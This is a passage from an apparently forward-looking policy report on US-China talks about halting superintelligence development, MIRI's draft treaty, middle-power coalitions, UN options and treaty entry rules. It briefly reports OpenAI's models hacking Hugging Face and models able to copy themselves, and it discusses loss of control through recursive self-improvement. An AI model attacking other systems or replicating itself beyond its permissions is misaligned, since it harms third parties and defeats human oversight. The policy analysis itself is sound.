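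The council must also approve challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site that another state finds suspicious. The consensus rule seems to let either power block an inspection of its own facilities. Scher and colleagues would partly make up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence alongside the technical body's work. They cite the Cold War missile treaties, which left verification largely to the two sides.

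### What each side would give up

The United States would give up more than China. It would lose its lead in AI, and the halt would hurt American companies and investors who have bet heavily on better models. Foreign inspectors might also learn secrets from American data centres. In exchange, the United States would get a binding halt in China, which it cannot get by stopping on its own.

However, a halt would leave the United States ahead, at least at first. People could keep using existing models, and the best of those are American. Since nobody could legally train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a Chinese company that was behind when the treaty began would have trouble catching up. China might therefore see the halt as keeping it in second place permanently. The United States, meanwhile, would lose the chance to extend its lead or turn it into a decisive military or economic advantage.

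Chinese officials have historical reasons to fear this. Tong Zhao, an arms control researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, argues in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists tend to distrust any deal with a country whose technology is ahead of theirs. Foreign powers imposed "unequal treaties" on China in the 19th century, and officials remain wary of deals that might slow the country's development. An equal veto on the council would ease some of that worry, since China would have as much say over American training as the United States has over China's.

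China might gain in other ways too. Roytburg reports that looser American controls on advanced chips were among Xi's top requests in September. Under the treaty, inspectors would watch how China used its chips, so China would have a much stronger case for buying them. A halt at the frontier might also disrupt China's plans less than America's. The Chinese government treats AI as a driver of "comprehensive national power", according to the Atlantic Council's *It’s time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, but it gives priority to applying AI in factories, public services and the armed forces. The treaty would let much of that continue with existing models.

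Even if both governments preferred this bargain to a race, each would suspect the other of planning to cheat. Scher and colleagues predict that each would assume the other was hiding chips. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Chinese experts also questioned American motives, arguing in the state-run Global Times that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). They had some grounds for this, because Amodei himself had warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk".

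Americans have suspicions of their own. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that when the two leaders met in May, Beijing wanted to buy time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. If so, Chinese interest in AI safety could be a way to get chips. That interest could also be sincere, since a government can worry about losing control of AI and still want better chips.

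### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years. The two governments announced new channels for consultation, but the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how useful these would be. A more hopeful assessment from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) held that the meeting had helped make strategic dialogue on AI more pragmatic, and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

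US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September as the two countries prepared for their next summit. China's commerce ministry said afterwards that they had held their first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

In public, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China's position was the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Hours later, standing beside Trump at the White House, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that the development of AI "is always under human control". Roytburg concludes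 that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy did not fully match.

Trump's position was close to that of other leading Republicans. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said the week before that a moratorium would lose America its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent, who led the American side of the safety talks, wanted laboratories held accountable for what they made, but he also thought it important to stay ahead. In April he had told the Wall Street Journal that if the United States did not win in AI, "it's game over".

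The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the main points on AI from a White House fact sheet published after the summit. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and had agreed to use Trump's new name for the technology. They would also create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments announced the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

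It is hard to tell how useful the channel will be. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what a notification would contain. These details matter for incidents like one that summer, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its chief executive told the UN Security Council that his team fought back with an open Chinese model because the safeguards on closed American models got in the way. A system that attacks one company could attack others abroad, so China would have good reason to want a warning. But Washington might regard an attack by one company's AI on another company as a domestic matter and tell Beijing nothing.

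### Shenzhen, and what only one side has reported

The leaders met again on 19 November, when China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, devotes one sentence to Xi's remarks on AI, in which he called for more communication and coordination to guard against its security risks and keep it under human control. In the same report, Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as an area for cooperation. Xinhua used the American term only for Trump's remarks and wrote "artificial intelligence" for Xi's, so Beijing does not seem to have adopted the vocabulary that the White House said both sides had agreed on.

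Trump gave a fuller but looser account. He said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Yet at the same talks he again opposed worldwide rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). A president who objects to international bodies telling America what to do might still accept a deal with one rival in which America had a veto, and the MIRI council would begin as such a deal. His worry about innovation is a bigger obstacle, because it would apply to any limit on development, whoever agreed to it.

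Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen. According to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), he said in a television interview on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Voice of America noted that month that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement, and Xinhua's report does not mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

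The idea has a precedent in late 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden committed their countries to keeping humans in control of any decision to launch a nuclear strike, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Bessent's version would cover every military decision, but it is vaguer. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on. Until China confirms the agreement, it is best treated as one American official's description of a conversation.

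Washington was also tightening restrictions on Chinese companies around the time of the meeting, according to Udinmwen. The advanced chips that Xi wanted in September do not appear in Xinhua's account of November. Tighter controls help the United States keep its lead, and a larger lead would give it more time to be careful. But the controls also strengthen the Chinese belief that American talk of safety is a cover for containment.

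None of these understandings limits AI development. A laboratory in either country could train a model of any size, hand all its research over to AI and build a superintelligence without breaking any known agreement between Trump and Xi. In May, CSIS expected the two to meet four times in 2026, and the fourth meeting could take place at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What Beijing means by human control

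Xi used almost the same words about human control at the last two meetings. Taken literally, they could support a halt. If nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control, a government committed to keeping AI "always" under control should not allow anyone to build one. But Xi did not draw that conclusion in his Washington remarks, and it does not appear in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen. The phrase fits much weaker policies too, such as requiring an off switch or forbidding AI to launch missiles. Roytburg points out that the phrase closely echoed what several speakers had told the Security Council the day before, which let Beijing present itself as the responsible party while Trump dismissed guardrails.

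The Chinese leadership seems aware of more extreme possibilities. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, carried an article on an "intelligence explosion", the very rapid growth in capability that recursive self-improvement could bring. Specialists on China follow the journal because it shows which ideas the Party considers fit for its officials. The article is reasonable evidence that Party theorists take the possibility seriously, but weak evidence about policy, because a government that expects an intelligence explosion might try either to prevent it or to make sure it happens in China first.

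Chinese companies are openly working towards the second outcome. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AI would develop towards superintelligence in three stages, ending with systems that improve themselves and surpass people. He probably could not have made this a public goal if the government firmly opposed it. Beijing may not believe that such systems are close, and so may see little harm in tolerating the ambition. American officials who see China's biggest companies racing towards superintelligence will find it hard to believe that Xi wants to stop it. Chinese officials can see OpenAI doing the same.

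### Whether a shared danger is enough

Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubt that either government is about to hold back. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), they write that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but still have plenty to talk about. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is also doubtful but does not rule out a slowdown. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

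Some of these sceptics think a slowdown is the wrong goal. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that even leading scientists do not yet know how to keep more powerful AI safe, so improving safety in each country matters far more than having both adopt the same measures. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) holds that the United States could pursue AI safety with China without trusting it, sharing frontier models or slowing down. This advice would be good if safety research could keep pace with the models, but it offers little protection if, as Scher and colleagues believe, alignment may take decades and the race will end sooner.

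Those who expect more from diplomacy point out that enemies have cooperated before. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear war and to stop other states from getting the bomb, because both saw that the alternative was disastrous. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* applies the same reasoning to AI, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten both Americans and Chinese.

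The comparison is more encouraging about crisis communications than about a halt. The superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons from others after they had built thousands of their own, whereas a halt would require the United States and China to give up something that neither has yet and each hopes to have first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a closer precedent for a halt. It barred both sides from building nationwide missile defences, which each feared would upset the balance between them, and lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

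A small calculation helps to show when a shared danger would be enough to make halting the better choice. Suppose a government gives a halt by both countries a value of 100, winning the race 120, losing it 60 and a catastrophe 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so without any danger racing is worth 90. Now suppose that any race, whether one country runs it or both, has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. This lowers the value of winning to 84, of losing to 42 and of a race between both countries to 63. If the government thinks its rival will halt with probability *q*, it can expect *100q + 42(1 − q)* from halting and *84q + 63(1 − q)* from racing. Halting is better when *q* is above 21/37, or about 57%.

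| Chance of catastrophe | Race while the rival halts | Both race | Halt while the rival races | Confidence needed to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 | 81 | 54 | No level is enough |
| 30% | 84 | 63 | 42 | 57% |
| 50% | 60 | 45 | 30 | 27% |

At 10% danger, this government would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, because racing alone is worth 108 and a joint halt only 100. Both governments would be better off halting together than racing each other, but each would be tempted to cheat. Above about 17%, neither would be tempted to cheat, but each would still fear being left behind. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) addresses this second situation, arguing that a pact can work without trust if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained. Inspections can supply that confidence. At 10%, they would also have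 to make cheating fail or leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied.

These values are invented, and changing them changes the answer. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction should be enough reason to stop, and for some governments it would be. Suppose a government valued winning at 105 and losing at 95, because any outcome that people survive is far better than extinction. Facing a 10% danger, it would halt once it was 45% confident that its rival would too. The decision therefore depends heavily on how leaders compare defeat with extinction. Bessent's "game over" suggests that at least one senior official considers the two worryingly close.

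The size of the American lead matters as well. Lawfare published an argument that if China has drawn level, the two countries should race less, because neither can count on winning. The calculation supports this, since at a 10% danger, a country sure to win values a race at 108, more than a joint halt, while a country with an even chance values it at 81. Parity would therefore make an agreement more attractive. But waiting for parity is risky, because in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions for as long as the race continues.

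On present evidence, the sceptics are right about the near future. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and the summits of 2026 have not shown otherwise. But incidents or new research could change leaders' minds. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, accepted that the September dialogue would not produce a treaty but urged the two sides to use it to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. Neither government has announced that they did. Discussing these subjects at the next exchange, or even agreeing on which incidents each side must report, would be better evidence of a change of mind than another promise to keep AI under human control.

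## What part do other countries and the United Nations have?

Other countries have as much to lose from the race as the United States and China, but far less say in it. They could wait for those two to reach an agreement and then join it, or they could act first, as a group or through the United Nations. In autumn 2026 dozens of governments asked for more control over frontier AI, though they did not call for a halt in either of the main joint texts they signed.

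### Who should join first

MIRI's draft treaty, written by Scher and colleagues, starts with the two leading powers. It could therefore take effect quickly and would cover most of the world's AI computing power from the first day, but either power could block it by refusing to join. Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because the first article allows only parties to the treaty to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

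*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) describes how a coalition of middle powers could press other states into accepting inspection rules when neither superpower has joined. Middle powers are states with diplomatic, industrial or scientific weight that do not lead the AI race, such as Canada, Norway or Japan. The inspection rules themselves would come from a separate framework, such as MIRI's. Coalition members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on penalties that grow heavier as an outsider's research becomes more dangerous. All members would apply each penalty together, so that a superpower could not easily aim its whole retaliation at one of them.

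The coalition's measures would start only once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so the first countries to sign would not face a superpower's anger alone. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow. Eventually one superpower might see that it could isolate the other by joining, and then both would have a reason to join.

The population figure is harder to reach. By rough arithmetic, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 30% of world GDP but only about 9% of the world's people. Rich democracies therefore could not start the agreement by themselves. They would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, and those governments would want something in return.

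The group's earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, explains why middle powers might take such a risk. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, whoever has the best system also improves it fastest, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. A middle power then cannot catch up or make the leaders stop. It can only side with one superpower and hope that its ally respects its sovereignty after winning, a strategy Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". This strategy gives no protection if the winner loses control of its own AI.

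The United States could still break up the coalition by offering one member a trade deal and threatening another with tariffs, and a government would hold out only if it was convinced that superintelligence threatened its survival. Amadori and colleagues also concede that the plan depends on timing, because a superpower that believed it was close to total victory might accept even complete economic isolation for a while.

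A third design opens the treaty to every state from the beginning, as Miotti proposed in 2023. It has the best claim to legitimacy, because every country would help write the rules that all must obey, and Miotti wanted the benefits of safe AI shared globally. Its weakness is speed, since nearly two hundred governments would bargain over the text, and those least willing to accept limits could delay or weaken it. If they finished without the United States and China, the treaty would not cover most of the world's computing power.

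### What middle powers could withhold

Other countries' best-known source of leverage is the supply chain for chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's AI processors. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in the printing, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

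If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, the supply of new ones would shrink within months. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines, factories would keep using the ones they had, perhaps for years, although they rely on ASML for servicing and spare parts. In either case, the chips already in data centres would keep working, so these measures are better at slowing the next generation of AI than at stopping work on the present one.

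The places with the most control over the chip supply chain also depend heavily on American protection. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, Japan and South Korea host American troops, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. So far, their control over the supply chain has mostly served American interests. Since 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

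China can retaliate too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their order within about two months. A coalition that confronted both superpowers over AI would have to withstand much greater pressure.

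Other countries can also use access to their markets as leverage, and the European Union, with about 450 million people, has the most. Its AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell there. However, a country that shut out American models would also hurt itself. The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* describes G7 economies (those of the seven large industrial democracies) building around AI they do not control. A threat to shut out American models would be more credible if hospitals, banks and ministries had a substitute ready.

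Governments such as Norway and the United Arab Emirates can also bargain with sites for data centres, since they can set conditions before they provide land and electricity. But a company that dislikes the conditions can build elsewhere. Talent is even harder to use as leverage, because a democracy cannot easily stop its researchers from moving to California. It may be more useful as a source of influence. For example, Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, addressed the UN Security Council in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

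Much of the advice to middle powers is to use these assets to gain a larger share of AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, technology and talent to keep meaningful independence, especially if their governments buy from one another. Chatham House, a London institute, suggests that a country specialise until it is indispensable in one part of the supply chain. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* expects American companies to build superintelligence, perhaps leaving the United States with 99% of world GDP. It recommends that allies exploit America's need for their help to beat China. It also proposes training superintelligence to guarantee middle countries equal access to frontier AI, though that guarantee is worth very little if nobody can yet give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

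*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier AI together, as European countries did with Airbus. It forecast that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China nearly $100 billion, so the partners would start far behind. They would also add a competitor to the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with the same settings as before and no team knowing anyone's capability, adding a third bitter rival raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 33%. The partners could reply that their own project would give them something to trade away in a treaty. This would be reasonable if they announced in advance that they would stop when the others did, but a country cannot use its chips and markets to demand both a halt and a larger role in the race.

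### What Finland and Norway asked for

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published on 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They call on governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also urge UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

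*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a release from the Finnish president's office, reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Aguirre wrote of 22 countries, but two of the leaders were from Finland and one was from the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and Türkiye, and by late October Bello counted 29 countries and the Commission. The United States and China did not sign at the launch, and the Netherlands was the only one of the four places that matter most in making AI chips that did.

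The 20 countries have roughly 15% of world GDP and 6% of the world's population, so they would not meet Amadori and colleagues' thresholds even if they all turned the call into a binding treaty. If India and Japan joined them, they would meet both.

The call is for oversight and does not mention a halt. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, came closest to asking for a slower pace when he said in the Finnish release that development must proceed at a speed that lets people keep control. A company could meet the first demand by testing each model before release and still build stronger ones. A week after the launch, the policy director of Aguirre's institute responded that governments must press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, a step the call does not include.

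Bello points out that states cannot meet when a threshold is crossed, as the third demand requires, if they have not agreed where it lies and cannot tell when a company has crossed it. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University found that two companies' models could copy themselves, an ability the researchers considered a red line. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. The most advanced systems are also the hardest for outsiders to observe. Bengio and others warned in September that companies would first use AI internally to automate AI research, so testing before deployment could come too late.

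The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which Emmanuel Macron arranged on 9 November, goes somewhat further. Developers promise to have ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Governments and companies also promise shared methods for evaluating models, a public collection of non-sensitive results, and warnings to one another about serious incidents. They intend to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

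The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six signatories, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and called for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Within a day, the Dutch version had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the signatories and verification to these areas. Verification is a useful addition because a halt would need it far more than the other three, but the declaration does not explain who would verify what.

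OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, so the declaration covers some of the most important companies. Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed. CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the text lacks enforcement power. The text also sets no shared limit on risk. The promise of a shutdown mechanism ensures at most that a company can stop, and each company still decides when it should.

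### A stability board for technology

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants a permanent body. In a speech at Davos in early 2026, he called on middle powers to work together against great powers. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a policy adviser at a later meeting in Ottawa complained that little had followed. In June, Canadian lawmakers campaigned for a treaty, which could bind its members, unlike a speech or a joint statement.

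Carney's idea took shape at the G7 summit that month. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules, but that the meeting produced nothing binding. Sam Altman suggested a forum in which countries could set standards together. Carney, a former central banker, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI executive cited by Hemmadi (2026).

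The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including China's and America's, to watch for dangers and agree on standards. It has no treaty behind it and cannot fine anyone. Members put the standards into their own law and review one another's progress. Many countries' banks have become safer under rules the board helped to coordinate. A similar body for AI could start quickly because no parliament would have to ratify it.

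The comparison is weaker for AI for three reasons. Bank regulators already had legal authority to examine a bank's accounts, but few governments have similar powers over an unreleased model. Countries also take years to review one another's compliance. Finally, the financial board was created after a crisis that the world survived, while an AI board would have to prevent a first disaster. An AI board could still define reportable incidents, agree on capability thresholds and train inspectors, all of which a later treaty would need.

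Its value would depend largely on who joined. Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere, who was at the June meeting, spoke at a technology conference the next day of aligning standards "between the democracies". A group of democracies would agree more easily, but it would exclude China, which has the American laboratories' nearest competitors. Carney has kept open the possibility of including China. He met Xi in Shenzhen on 17 November, and they agreed to strengthen cooperation, according to the Canadian account of the meeting. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) points out that the account gives no mechanism or timetable. The next day Carney told the Asia-Pacific summit that the lack of global rules was an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026).

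The board did not yet exist in early December. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed such an organisation with other governments in September (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he was still saying that the world needed one very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

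Canada has moved faster on building capacity. At their summit in Montreal on 30 October, Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future". Canada joined Europe's joint supercomputing programme, which gives its researchers and businesses access to JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful machines, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) also promised to work together on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure". Shared computing power could help them test models themselves and depend less on American companies, although JUPITER runs on American-designed chips. Sharing computing power does not give them the right to see what those companies are training, which Bello had urged them to demand together.

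### What the United Nations can and cannot do

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where its new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the report's evidence on human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. By September the panel was also worried about control of AI. Aguirre reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

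The next day the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders. On 23 September, the day after Trump rejected any global scheme to govern AI, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing and better disclosure of incidents, none of which would by itself stop a training run.

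The Security Council's decisions can bind every UN member, including those that voted against them or had no vote. In Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, it ordered all states to pass laws against helping terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could in principle also order all states to forbid training AI models above a compute threshold. But the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto such an order. The council is therefore of little use for forcing a halt on the two leaders, the United States and China, though it might be the quickest way to extend a halt to other countries once those two had agreed.

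No state has a veto in the General Assembly. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty in the Geneva conference that negotiated it, so supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Middle powers could take an AI treaty to the Assembly in the same way. The vote would give them an agreed text and some moral authority, but each state would still choose whether to join. India, for example, has not joined the test ban.

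The UN may contribute most by doing work that the two powers would struggle to do credibly. A scientific panel that neither power controls can assess the danger, and the Global Fund for AI that Guterres announced in July could help poorer countries share the benefits. Whether the panel and the fund grow will depend partly on his successor, so Hickok and colleagues treat the choice of the next Secretary-General as critical for AI.

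### When should a treaty take effect?

A treaty normally specifies which states, or how many, must ratify it before it takes effect. A few governments can delay the treaty if this condition is too strict, but a condition that is too loose may let it take effect without the states that matter.

| Treaty | Opened | Who had to ratify | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | The US, the Soviet Union, the UK and 40 others | 1970 |
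| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption | 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Any 65 states | 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | 44 named states | Not yet |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging precedent for starting with an incomplete group. China and France already had nuclear weapons when it took effect and did not join until 1992, yet the treaty became the basis for inspections in most of the world. Their absence still did harm. In 1983 American officials concluded that China was helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The world has so far survived a few additional nuclear powers because each can deter the others. It might not survive one additional developer of superintelligence, so an AI treaty could safely start without China only if it had some other way to stop Chinese development. Scher and colleagues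 also note that the nuclear treaty contains an existing threat, while theirs tries to prevent one from arising.

The test-ban treaty shows the opposite danger, that of requiring too many countries to agree. It cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear reactors or research programmes have ratified it, a rule meant to ensure that no likely nuclear power could stay outside. Thirty years later, several of them, including the United States and China, still have not ratified it. Even if each of the 44 had been 95% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all would do so was only about 10%. In practice their decisions are not independent, since some governments refuse to ratify before their rivals do.

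Even so, the treaty changed behaviour. In the 25 years after 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons, and the monitoring network that signatories built in the meantime detected all six North Korean tests. An AI treaty could likewise build its inspection system before its main rules took effect. However, a nuclear explosion can be detected from thousands of kilometres away, whereas inspectors would need access to data centres to check on training runs, and the United States and China would have to grant it. The leading nuclear powers had also finished most of the testing they needed by 1996, while AI companies would be giving up work they still want to do.

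The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect once 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the chemicals' use had ratified it, without naming any state whose ratification was required. An AI treaty could use the same rule with computing power in place of chemicals. The United States has about 75% of the counted supercomputing power and China 15%, so a two-thirds threshold could be met without China but not without the United States. The threshold would have to be above 85% to require both.

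The protocol also restricted trade with non-parties in the chemicals and in products that contained them, so a country outside it risked losing suppliers and customers. Amadori and colleagues rely on the same mechanism. Every UN member eventually joined the protocol, but trade restrictions were only part of the reason. Companies were developing substitutes that they could sell at a profit, poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped to pay their costs. A company that believes superintelligence would win it the whole market has no equally profitable substitute. Small violations of the protocol also mattered less because there was time to correct them, which there might not be under a halt. Scientists discovered in 2018 that factories, mostly in eastern China, were releasing a banned gas, and the ozone layer continued to recover after they stopped.

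The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some support for starting a treaty without a great power. Once 65 states had ratified it, the US Senate had a deadline to act before the rules took effect. American chemical companies supported ratification, partly because the convention would restrict their trade if the United States stayed out, and the country joined with four days left. But the US government had helped write the convention and had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. Middle powers could hope for a similar result on AI only after the US government had largely accepted the treaty's aim.

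Different duties could begin at different times to avoid this dilemma. Middle powers could start reporting incidents, counting chips and preparing inspections as soon as a modest number had joined. The halt would begin only once the United States and China had joined too. No country would lose an advantage by signing early, and the two powers would have working institutions to join when they were ready. Amadori and colleagues want pressure to begin earlier, at the 20% thresholds, because they doubt that the two powers would ever be ready without it.

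### Permanent second place

Many governments could object that a treaty run by the United States and China would make all other countries permanently inferior. Under MIRI's draft, a country that hoped to catch up would need permission from the countries ahead of it.

The nuclear precedent gives other countries reason to be suspicious. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967, and forbids everyone else to acquire one. In return, the five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All five still have nuclear weapons, and the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998.

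A halt would be fairer in one important respect, because the two founders would also give up the superintelligence they forbade to others. Continuing the race could leave other countries much further behind, judging by Forethought's figure of 99% of world GDP. But a country could support a halt and still reject a council of two, demanding a say in how inspectors treat its hospitals, universities and companies.

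Sharing the benefits would answer part of the objection. Countries that join the treaty could receive access to existing models and supervised computing power for medicine, science and public services, and help paying for them. The Montreal fund suggests that poorer countries will accept limits more readily when richer ones pay some of the cost. But a country that gets its AI from two suppliers would still depend on them, unless the treaty gave it a right to access that neither could withdraw during a dispute.

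Seats on the council would give other countries some of that protection. India, the EU, an African state and one of the chip-making countries might each have a vote, for example. If each also had a veto, the council could deadlock as easily as the Security Council. The treaty could instead require broad agreement, including that of both founders, to loosen a limit on training, but let a majority approve medical projects or order an inspection. Washington and Beijing would dislike inspections they could not block, but other countries would have more reason to believe that the rules applied to the founders too.

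A sunset clause, which ends an arrangement on a fixed date, could answer the complaint about permanence. The nuclear treaty originally had a similar clause, which required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, with the five nuclear powers still armed. An expiry date for the halt would be dangerous, since nobody knows when researchers will learn to control a superintelligence. It would be safer for only the founders' privileges to expire, so that their special vetoes lapsed after, say, ten years while the limits on training stayed in force. The United States and China might refuse to sign on those terms. Middle powers would have the best chance of securing them before the treaty began, while the founders still needed Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and other countries' signatures to make it work.

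## What would be done about states that refuse or cheat?

A government that joins a halt gives up something valuable in exchange for other governments' promises. It will comply only if it can see that they have stopped too and that no outsider can overtake it. The Soviet Union could expand its biological weapons programme in secret partly because the convention it had joined did not provide for inspections. Governments deciding whether to sign an AI treaty would probably look first at its articles on inspection and punishment.

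Scher and colleagues wrote those articles in unusual detail in the MIRI draft. They think the plan is technically feasible if governments adopt it soon. Most of it depends on locating and monitoring AI chips.

### From operations to chips

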